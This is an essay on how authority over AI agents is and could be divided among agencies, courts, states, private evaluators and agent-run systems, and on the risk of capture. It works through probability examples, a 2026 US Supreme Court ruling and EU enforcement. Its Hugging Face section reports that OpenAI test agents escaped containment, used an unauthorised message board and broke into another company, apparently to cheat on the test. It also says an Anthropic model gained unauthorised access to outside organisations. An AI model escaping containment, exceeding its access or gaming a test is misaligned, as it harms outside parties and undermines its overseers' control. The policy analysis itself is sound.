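Whether dividing power among agencies slows decisions depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 0.5 chance of reaching a decision within a day. If all three must agree, the chance of action within the day falls to about 0.13, but if any one can act alone, it rises to about 0.88. Speed is therefore more an argument against requiring joint consent than against division itself. A single command also has the advantage of giving consistent orders. With separate agencies, one might respond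 to an emergency by telling a bank to shut down an AI agent at once while another tells it to keep the agent running so that investigators can trace its connections.

### One body for the world

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) gave an early account of the cases for and against centralisation at the international level, where Hobbes's problem is most acute. They drew on the history of trade and environmental treaties.

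Cihon and colleagues give an example of separate bodies working against each other when nobody is in charge of them. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases that climate negotiators wanted to limit. Governments took decades to resolve the conflict. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Cihon and colleagues also argue that centralisation costs less. Poor countries and civil society groups can't afford to attend meetings everywhere, and each separate organisation has to hire its own scarce experts in machine learning.

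One counterargument is that central bodies are slow to set up and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. A world AI body could face the same delay while the technology kept changing. Until it was set up, it couldn't respond to an emergency, whereas an existing agency could issue an order overnight.

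Cihon and colleagues find that the risk of capture provides arguments both for and against a central body. They note that a central body gives lobbyists one place to go, and cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But powerful companies and states can afford to send people to every forum and weaker groups can't, so many small bodies may all hear mainly from the same few participants. The powerful can also move a dispute to whichever forum suits them, as rich countries did when they moved intellectual property from one United Nations body to another and then to the World Trade Organization.

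The paper concludes that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that a bad one would be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to remove and would block anything better. It does not choose a side, and recommends first watching whether the existing bodies start to coordinate and fill the gaps by themselves. That was reasonable advice in 2020, when there was more time to wait.

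### An American commission

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (September 2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called for a single national regulator with authority to investigate AI companies, require regular reports from them, make rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein left open whether it should license companies, and called all his notes on its design tentative.

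Such a commission would make rules, look for breaches and punish them, which is close to the combination Montesquieu feared. Sunstein's main safeguard is that courts would review its rules and fines. He would also give it five members instead of one head, because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. This divides authority inside a single enforcer. If each member has an independent 0.2 chance of capture, the chance that a captor controls a majority is about 0.06.

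That figure is useless if one person can replace all five. Sunstein thinks there is a good argument for making the commission independent of the president, to reduce political pressure. But he doubts Congress can still do this after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He suggests the president might publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would be embarrassing.

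Sunstein also says AI companies could pay for the commission. The Office of Thrift Supervision is a bad precedent, since it depended on fees from banks that could leave for another regulator. A compulsory charge on every AI company would be safer, because no company could threaten to take its fees to another regulator.

Another of Mukunda's arguments for a single expert agency is that companies can plan around rules they dislike but not around rules that change every four years. He accepts that capture has caused American regulators to fail before. Boeing lobbied for a more relaxed aviation regulator, and 346 people later died in two crashes of its 737 MAX. He proposes insulating the agency from politics, but thinks the court's ruling has made this practically impossible. He therefore wants AI companies to use their political influence to strengthen the government. George Stigler would presumably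 have expected them to lobby for a regulator that suited them.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis draws the opposite conclusion from the same ruling. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that any new federal AI regulator would answer to the White House. He would rather have an independent board write a standard for AI companies and outside auditors check that each company follows it.

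His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession set up an international committee to write standards, and insiders ran it for the next quarter of a century. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became a separate board, whose members worked full time, gave up their links with firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over who joins the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

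This is a promising way to keep both companies and presidents from writing the rules. But Gadinis's history also supports the case for a strong enforcer, because the club reformed under pressure from a strong regulator, and its standards bind companies because governments require them. If AI companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have a reason to please them. And an auditor who finds a dangerous agent can report it but can't switch it off.

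### Which failure is worse

Advocates of one strong enforcer mostly fear that nobody will act because the agencies are weak, blame each other or can't agree, while advocates of division mostly fear that the wrong person will gain control of the only agency that matters. Asterisk belongs to the second group. It points out that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in the first week of his term, so a policy that relied on a cooperative executive disappeared almost at once. As an example of a danger beyond neglect, it describes how the defence department tried to designate Anthropic, an AI company, as a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

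The choice between a strong agency and a divided system can depend on how likely capture is. Suppose a strong agency stops 90 per cent of dangerous releases while it is honest and none after its capture, and a divided system stops 60 per cent no matter who is captured. The strong agency does better on average if its chance of capture is below one third. Sunstein and Mukunda want to make the agency independent to keep that chance low, while Gadinis thinks presidential control makes the chance too high.

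The average does not show how failures cluster. A divided system might miss some dangerous releases every year, whereas a captured national agency might miss all of them for four years in a row. If a single release could do irreversible harm, those four years may be far more dangerous than consistently mediocre enforcement. But a divided system that misses 40 per cent of dangerous releases every year would also let through one that does irreversible harm before long.

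Asterisk concedes that distributed authority can delay good policies as well as bad ones, and one of its examples suggests a compromise. Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court. The department would have the first chance to act, and everybody would know whom to blame for a delay, but it could not block the case by doing nothing. A hostile department could still hastily reject the complaint before the deadline. The same arrangement could work for dangerous AI agents, with a national agency acting first and the states able to step in if it doesn't, but the deadline would have to be hours instead of months.

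## Who holds authority over AI agents now, and proposals to divide it

The current division of authority over AI agents developed piecemeal among governments, courts and private groups on both sides of the Atlantic. Nearly all of them can question a developer, but far fewer can compel an answer, and fewer still can take an agent out of use.

### What each body can do

The table sets out the powers of the main bodies over a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026.

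| Body | Can compel | Can block | Can fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, the US government's testing centre | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |
| US Commerce Department | Licence applications from exporters | Foreign access to models under export controls | Firms that break export rules |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents, in a consumer-protection inquiry | Unfair or deceptive practices | Mainly firms that break an earlier order or rule |
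| State attorneys general | Documents, by subpoena | Nothing without a court | Nobody without a court |
| Courts | Evidence in a case before them | Practices that break the law | Whatever the law allows |
| European Commission | Documents and access to models | The supply of a model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |
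| Private evaluators | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is a tiny division of the Commerce Department that tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for such testing. CAISSI cannot compel or block anything, but it can embarrass a company by publishing what it finds. By November 2026, however, it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

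The Commerce Department can act quickly and forcefully. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the controls as effectively a licensing regime. The confrontation led to the takedown of two of the company's models, Fable and Mythos. The government can therefore already stop a model without the commission that Sunstein wants. But the power belongs to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at will, and anyone who influences the secretary could turn it against a rival as easily as against a dangerous model.

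It is less clear what other federal bodies could do if an agent broke into somebody's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-crime law, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and when an agent does so unprompted, it is hard to say who, if anyone, intended it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers over whether to rely on that law, the Federal Trade Commission's rules or new legislation.

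State attorneys general have broader tools, because consumer-protection law covers almost any business. They can subpoena documents, then ask a court for penalties and orders. When Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, it sought up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land (2026). The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If a chatbot misled a million Floridians, that might count as a million violations, while a single break-in might count as only a few. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has also required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026.

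The European Commission has the fullest set of powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can first demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, using outside experts and the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises, make them legally binding and close the matter, which could produce a quick remedy or a weak settlement.

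Within Europe, this arrangement is closer to one strong enforcer than to a divided system. Christoph compares it favourably with the enforcement of European privacy law by authorities in 27 countries, some of which are understaffed and inconsistent. But the AI Office is understaffed too. Before its powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

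Britain set up its AI Security Institute as a research body, without a regulator's powers. The institute has had an incident with one of its own agents. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it then worked with GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove what the agent had left there, suspend the account and warn affected users. Testing bodies run risky agents themselves, so they need policing too.

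### The fight over preemption

The states can use their powers only as long as federal law leaves them room. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. A federal agency can sometimes displace one, but only by using authority that Congress has given it. The Comptroller of the Currency, for example, displaced California's ban on late fees by interpreting a banking statute. No comparable statute puts any agency in charge of AI, which supports the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in its position that neither a president nor an agency can erase the states' AI laws. EPIC has contested every federal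 attempt to do so since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the preemption covers laws on AI development, so a state could presumably still regulate how its hospitals or landlords use AI. In exchange, four leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind) would be audited twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates strongly opposed the draft,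 and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. An AI safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft would replace many enforcers that know little with one that knows more. Suppose ten states each have an independent 10% chance of detecting and acting on a serious breach by an AI developer. The chance that at least one acts is about 65%. For the public to gain, a federal auditor would have to do better than that, and keep doing so under every president. An honest auditor that inspected a developer's internal work twice a year might well manage it. But if someone captured the auditor, the states could not pass laws to compensate until the three years ran out.

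The dispute between the federal government and the states over who regulates AI is unresolved. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, and a court case over Colorado's law had become the main test of the states' position. A month later, EPIC was still disputing the administration's authority to stop the states.

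### The break-in at Hugging Face

One incident in 2026 involved nearly all of these bodies. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in environments that were supposed to be isolated. Some agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July.

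| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents | 3 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' part in it | 8 |
| 31 July | European Commission officials say they are in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | 18 |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 20 |
| 27 August | Redwood Research announces the investigation it published with METR | 45 |
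| 14 October | Euronews reports the Commission's formal questions to both companies | 93 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 126 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations | 144 |

According to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), Hugging Face, the victim, said on 16 July that it had detected and deflected the attack. OpenAI made its disclosure five days later, so the public did not depend entirely on OpenAI to learn that something had happened. This resembles the canals of Valencia, where a farmer whose field stays dry can make the accusation himself.

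The White House said within days that it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and halt the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The letter had no legal power to stop the tests, but it put the company on notice that destroying evidence would look very bad in court.

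The most detailed outside account came from two nonprofits, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quotes them as reporting that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

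By late August, the European Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the AI Act, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Anthropic was involved because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal proceedings might not open until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

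California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was quicker to go to court. In his suit, he calls OpenAI a public nuisance and asks a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also relies on the state's unfair-competition law and seeks civil penalties (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

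### If only one of them had been in charge

If METR had been the only enforcer, the public would have had a good account of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI would have faced no consequences. METR could not have entered OpenAI's offices without permission, and an investigator that depends on an invitation has some reason to stay welcome, however honest its staff are. The Decoder reported that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

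California has nearly the opposite problem, since it can punish OpenAI but says it cannot find out what happened. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has decided yet whether the complaint is fair. Even if it is, the state can ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over more.

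As the only enforcer, Bonta would also have been judging an arrangement he had helped create. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 after the company signed binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Canada's old Department of Transport had a similar conflict when it investigated crashes it might have helped cause. Bonta sued in the end, so the conflict evidently did not stop him, but a more cautious official might have preferred not to publicize that the commitments had failed.

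The Commission would have been a poor sole enforcer in July because its powers had not yet begun. Even now, the AI Act may not cover the incident, because it exempts research and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes a developer's internal tests. Stanciuc reports the opposing view that the escapes might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission were the only enforcer and lost this argument, nobody could act against OpenAI. California's case would not depend on this argument, because its nuisance and unfair-competition laws contain no such exemption.

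Federal agencies acting alone could have used voluntary tools, a disputed computer-crime law or export controls. The Commerce Department can use export controls quickly, but they are an odd tool for responding to an accident at a testing site. The agencies might have responded adequately if the White House had wanted them to. Under the June draft, the outcome for California would have depended on whether courts treated a general nuisance law as a law about AI development when a state applied it to a developer.

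The overlap therefore helped, because neither a gap in one law nor one official's reluctance could end the matter. It also made political influence less useful to OpenAI, since the fifteen attorneys general who wrote to the company were Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat. But it did not speed up the official response, which five months after the break-in consisted of questions, a letter, a lawsuit and a plan to investigate.

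Adding more oversight bodies also added little independent information, because METR, California and the Commission all wanted records that OpenAI held. If the company had lost or falsified its logs, all three would have failed together, whereas calculations of the benefits of redundancy often assume that failures are independent. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded from the summer's incidents that voluntary reports were insufficient and called for compulsory reporting, powers to investigate and a clearer view of the agents that companies use internally. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, also saw deep flaws in both the structures that oversee AI and the labs' own security.

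### Giving private evaluators legal force

One proposal would give private bodies like METR the authority they lacked in July. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would monitor the regulators and could revoke their licences.

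Hadfield and Clark's argument is mainly about expertise. Governments struggle to hire people who understand advanced AI and to keep their rules current. A private regulator could pay market salaries and would have a reason to invent better and cheaper ways to inspect agents, because these would win it customers.

The AI companies are the obvious candidates to capture a private regulator, because they would pay its fees and could move to a more lenient one. The main safeguard is the threat that the regulator will lose its licence. Suppose a regulator could earn an extra $10 million a year by going easy on its clients, and losing its licence would cost it $40 million. It will stay strict only if it thinks the government has more than a 25% chance of catching it within the year.

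The government might be able to judge a private regulator's performance on ordinary accidents by counting them, but rare disasters are much harder. If a strict regulator keeps the risk of a disaster at 1% a year, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. A lax regulator that lets the risk double still has about an 82% chance. After a decade without a disaster, the government would know almost nothing more about which kind it had licensed. It would have to examine the regulator's methods instead, which requires the experts it was trying to do without.

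A company could also try to capture the government office that licenses private regulators. If it succeeded, every private regulator would become ineffective at once, however many there were. Requiring private regulators to hold licences from several governments would help, as long as any one government could suspend a regulator for misconduct and the others honoured the suspension.

### Checks among people, companies, states and AI

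Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, think the problem starts with how governments classify AI. Legislators fit it into older categories, each with its own agencies and rules. In their account, the EU's AI Act treats AI partly as a product, partly as infrastructure and partly as an intermediary. They compare this to American policy on bitcoin, which tax authorities treat as property and futures regulators treat as a commodity. The authorities in such a patchwork overlap, as they do in polycentric governance, but have no shared idea of what they are trying to prevent.

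Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. They claim that these systems now exercise power in ways that a tool does not, but they do not claim that the systems are persons or conscious. Their framework maps five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over how they interpret events), authoritative (over binding decisions) and physical. They intend it to show where one of the four actors has gained too much power, so that the others can check it through a federal, polycentric system of government.

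Applied to the July break-in, the map shows that the state of California had plenty of authoritative power over OpenAI, but OpenAI had the epistemic power because it held the records. A list of agencies would not show this. OpenAI's agents also did their damage during testing, while Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite evidence that regulators concentrate on AI systems late in their development, when companies sell them or put them into use.

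Enterprises are the most likely to capture this system, because they own the AI that is supposed to be a separate actor. Montesquieu had the same complaint about Venice, whose three councils all drew their members from one nobility. If a company trains an AI system and can quickly retrain it, counting the two as separate centres of power exaggerates how divided power is. The state and the people would have to check the company through law, elections and lawsuits, and they could do so only with sources of information that the company's AI did not control.

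The framework also assumes liberal democracy and a market economy, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge. It offers little to people who want to restrain AI agents under a government with no checks on its power.

### Agents as lawmakers

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a more radical design that separates powers inside the system where the agents work. It addresses agents that belong to different owners and hire one another over the internet. No single owner can see the whole chain of work, and the agents together plan it, carry it out and judge the results. Ruan and Zhang call this a "Logic Monopoly".

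They measure the problem with a simple ratio. If E is the number of connections between the pieces of software doing a job, and V is the number that a particular person can see, then that person's inspectability is

I = V / E,

and the gap is 1 − I. Suppose that a job uses 300 programs, each of which calls on four others. There are 1,200 connections, and an owner who can see 240 of them has an inspectability of 0.2. AgentCity raises this to 1 by recording every connection on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards. Anyone can then see which program did which task and under what terms, though not what happened inside the program.

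The design has three branches. Agents legislate by proposing, debating and voting on rules. The result is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that carries out its own terms. Ordinary software executes the work within those contracts, and humans serve as judges. Every agent has a human owner on record, who bears the penalties for its conduct.

The agents that make rules cannot carry them out, the software cannot change them, and the human judges can punish but cannot start legislation or give orders. The branches also have access to different information. The rule-making agents know how well a job went but not the internal state of the software that did it. Only humans set the terms on which the system scores and penalises agents. If the humans neglect their duties, the software can automatically freeze suspicious work.

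Ruan and Zhang claim that this makes unconstitutional legislation "impossible, not merely punishable", because the software tests every proposed rule before it takes effect. Madison complained that written limits on power were only parchment barriers, and limits written in software are harder to ignore. But they apply only to actions taken through the software. OpenAI's agents talked on a message board that nobody had authorised and broke into a company that had not agreed to any rules. Agents in AgentCity could likewise make a private deal outside the system and then vote as agreed. If an agent causes harm outside the system, the remaining safeguard is the record of who owns it, which a victim could use to take the owner to an ordinary court.

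Several people or programs could capture AgentCity from within:

- The human founders write its basic contracts, which no agent can change. Publication of the contracts lets outsiders object, but only other humans with authority in the system can amend them.
- One owner might secretly run enough agents to dominate the votes. A registrar is supposed to tie each agent to its owner, and agents have to put money at stake. The design still assumes that most owners are reasonable.
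- Four kinds of official agent, called clerks, register members, run debates, inspect the work and turn decisions into code. They cannot vote, their acts are on the public record, and the human judges can review them.

The clerks seem to be the most serious weakness. The inspecting clerk prepares briefings on the evidence, so whoever controls it can influence anyone who relies on those briefings without approaching them. Firms already capture human regulators through information in this way. Ruan and Zhang treat the clerks as trustworthy for now and leave making them electable and testing them against attack to future work.

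Ruan and Zhang pre-registered an experiment to test the design. Between 50 and 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources and produce goods together. They examine whether the agents divide up the work, make useful rules for themselves, and serve their owners' goals as well as the group's, and whether the government still functions as the number of agents grows. Their benchmark is Elinor Ostrom's laboratory experiments, in which people achieved 37% of the possible gains without communication and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and punish one another.

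AI agents may not respond to institutions as people do. Ruan and Zhang cite a 2025 replication of Ostrom's work in which groups of five agents performed perfectly when they had both agreements and sanctions but failed when they could only talk, although talk alone had helped Ostrom's human players a great deal. This difference is a reason to test institutions on agents before relying on them, and the experiment does so on a larger scale than most earlier work. It is more relevant to cooperation than to capture, because agents that share resources well under trusted clerks might do much worse under a corrupt one.

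### Choosing a design for the setting

Different designs for governing AI agents suit different settings. A report published by the Australian government distinguishes singular, federated and polycentric governance. As these terms are usually used, governance is singular when one authority sets the rules for every agent, as a bank might for the agents on its network. It is federated when several organisations run their own agents under common rules, and polycentric when agents answer to separate authorities that have to deal with one another.

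A singular system depends on the honesty of the person in charge. A bank's management could tell its technicians to ignore an agent that makes money by breaking the rules, and only someone outside, such as a regulator or an auditor, could stop this. In a federation, the best target for capture is the committee that writes the common rules, and the largest member is the most likely to capture it. The other members can resist by outvoting that member or leaving, if they can manage without access to its agents. In a polycentric system, a company would have to influence many authorities, but it might need to influence only the weakest one if it can choose where its agents are based. The other authorities can prevent this by refusing to deal with agents from a place that does not police them.

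An agent can also move from one setting to another without anyone deciding to move it. OpenAI's test was under singular governance, with one company in charge of every agent and every rule. Once the agents reached Hugging Face, their conduct became a matter for another company, fifty states and the European Union, which had not agreed beforehand on who should act first.

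## Are separate bodies really independent?

California's attorney general and the European Commission have different laws, budgets and voters, so a company that won over one would still have to deal with the other. Other bodies are formally separate but not independent. Two federal commissions may answer to one president, two regulators may learn about AI from the same few companies, and two inspectors may read an agent's records with the same AI model. In each case, a single cause could disable both.

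The earlier example of three bodies in parallel shows how much this matters. Each had a 0.2 chance of capture, independently of the others, so a guilty firm escaped all three with a chance of only 0.008. As an illustration, keep each body's chance at 0.2, but let half of it come from a common cause that captures every body at once. The common cause has a chance of 0.1. If it doesn't happen, each body still has some separate chance x of capture, and the total must come to 0.2:

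0.1 + 0.9x = 0.2, so x is about 0.111.

The chance that all three fail is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or about 0.101.

| Bodies in parallel | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.100 |

However many bodies a government adds, the chance that they all fail never falls below 0.1. Joint consent also protects less, since the chance that three bodies all approve an abusive action rises from 0.008 to 0.101. Even if the common cause accounted for only 0.02 of each body's 0.2 chance of failure, the chance that three parallel bodies all fail would be about 0.026, more than three times the 0.008 for independent bodies.

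The example also suggests that effort is better spent on reducing the risk of the common cause than on reducing each body's separate risk. Halving the risk of the common cause would lower the chance of total failure from 0.101 to about 0.051, while halving each body's separate risk would lower it only to about 0.100.

### One party in several branches

James Madison expected the members of each branch to defend its powers. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American politics stopped working this way almost as soon as parties formed. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* describes the view they challenged as an orthodoxy that junior high school students can recite.

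Their argument is that members of Congress pursue their policies and careers mostly through a party, so they gain little by obstructing a president from their own party and a lot by obstructing one from the other party. The branches therefore check each other strongly when different parties hold them, and the checks may almost disappear when one party holds them all, although the constitution is the same in both cases.

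New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, written during Donald Trump's first term, agrees but considers a partial objection, that courts had blocked some of Trump's plans, including a ban on travel from certain countries. It argues in reply that the challenge came mainly from liberal judges, that the conservative Supreme Court approved the ban, and that nobody should expect the justices Trump appointed to resist him.

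Two rulings on 29 June 2026 give mixed evidence on whether judges are independent of the party that appointed them. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, all six Republican-appointed justices sided with Trump, and the other three dissented. In *Trump v. Cook*, he lost 5–4. Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett dissented, according to the ABA Journal, so two Republican appointees, Roberts and Kavanaugh, voted against a Republican president. Life tenure seems to give judges some independence from party, but the ruling in *Cook* depended on both of those votes.

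Another reply, The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021), accepts Levinson and Pildes's facts but denies that party rivalry can replace what Madison wanted. It argues that the separation of powers has broken down if members of Congress object to presidential overreach only when the other party holds the presidency. This matters because Congress's interest in its powers outlasts any election, whereas a party may stop objecting once its own candidate wins.

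The minority party keeps some power even when it loses every branch. *The Decline of American Government* points to the Senate's filibuster rule, which lets a minority block most legislation. The rule is a form of joint consent between parties. It can stop a captured majority from passing a law that favours a company, but it can also block an honest majority's attempt to give a regulator the powers it needs.

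The problem also arises outside the United States. In an abstract on Election Law Blog, the legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum argues that party and electoral systems can reverse a constitution's design, whether it separates powers or fuses them. For example, a three-party coalition in a parliamentary system may contain more real opposition than a president and congress of the same party.

An AI company that wins over the party in power may therefore gain allies in every branch of the federal government. The states offer some protection, since different parties usually govern different states. The attorneys general who acted against OpenAI in 2026 came from both parties.

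### One president over every agency

Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to stay independent when a new president takes office. It has five seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and its members serve seven-year terms. The law let a president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

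Slaughter sued and lost in the Supreme Court. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the majority held that the limit on removal violated the separation of powers. It considered the FTC's work of writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies to be executive power, which belongs to the president. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision in favour of an FTC commissioner whom Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed.

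Chief Justice Roberts argued for the majority that the constitution gives executive power to one person, who cannot answer for subordinates he is unable to dismiss. He relied heavily on the first Congress, which in 1789 debated who could remove department heads and, on his reading, decided that the constitution gave this power to the president. He also argued that dividing power makes accountability too diffuse, whereas if one person is in charge, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". In his view, agencies outside the president's control are still subject to politics because they tend to become more dependent on Congress.

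Job security protects captured officials as well as honest ones. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, described William Humphrey, the commissioner at the centre of the 1935 case, as a former congressman who owed his FTC seat mainly to party loyalty. Humphrey's close links with lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed may also have helped him get the seat.

Justice Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies in reliance on the 1935 decision. She argued that the other safeguards depend on protection from removal. Without it, a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the opposing party, cut any fixed term short, and even reduce a commission to its chair. The FTC had only two members left by then, both Republicans.

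The two sides also disagreed about Madison. Sotomayor quoted his 1789 remark that there might be strong reasons for the Comptroller of the Treasury, whose duties were partly judicial, not to serve at the president's pleasure. Roberts answered that Madison's actual proposal let the president remove the comptroller at any time.

The majority has a good argument about blame, much the same one that advocates of a single strong enforcer make, but the ruling also creates a common cause of capture. Gorsuch recognised this, although he voted for the ruling. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a hostile rule from a second, a judgment from a third and a prosecution for a new crime that a fourth had announced. He called these "now-coordinated powers". A president could presumably use the same control to protect a favoured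 company from all four.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other agencies now appear precarious. Sotomayor's list includes the regulators of nuclear power, energy supply and consumer products, the board that investigates chemical disasters, and the board that protects the civil service from political interference. Several would be natural overseers of AI agents that run power plants or are built into household products.

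The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is the main exception. PBS's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reported that Trump had tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court let her stay while she fought the case. Lawyers disagree about whether the Court ruled that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads the ruling that way. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President from Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) says that the Court considered no constitutional challenge, because the government had conceded the point.

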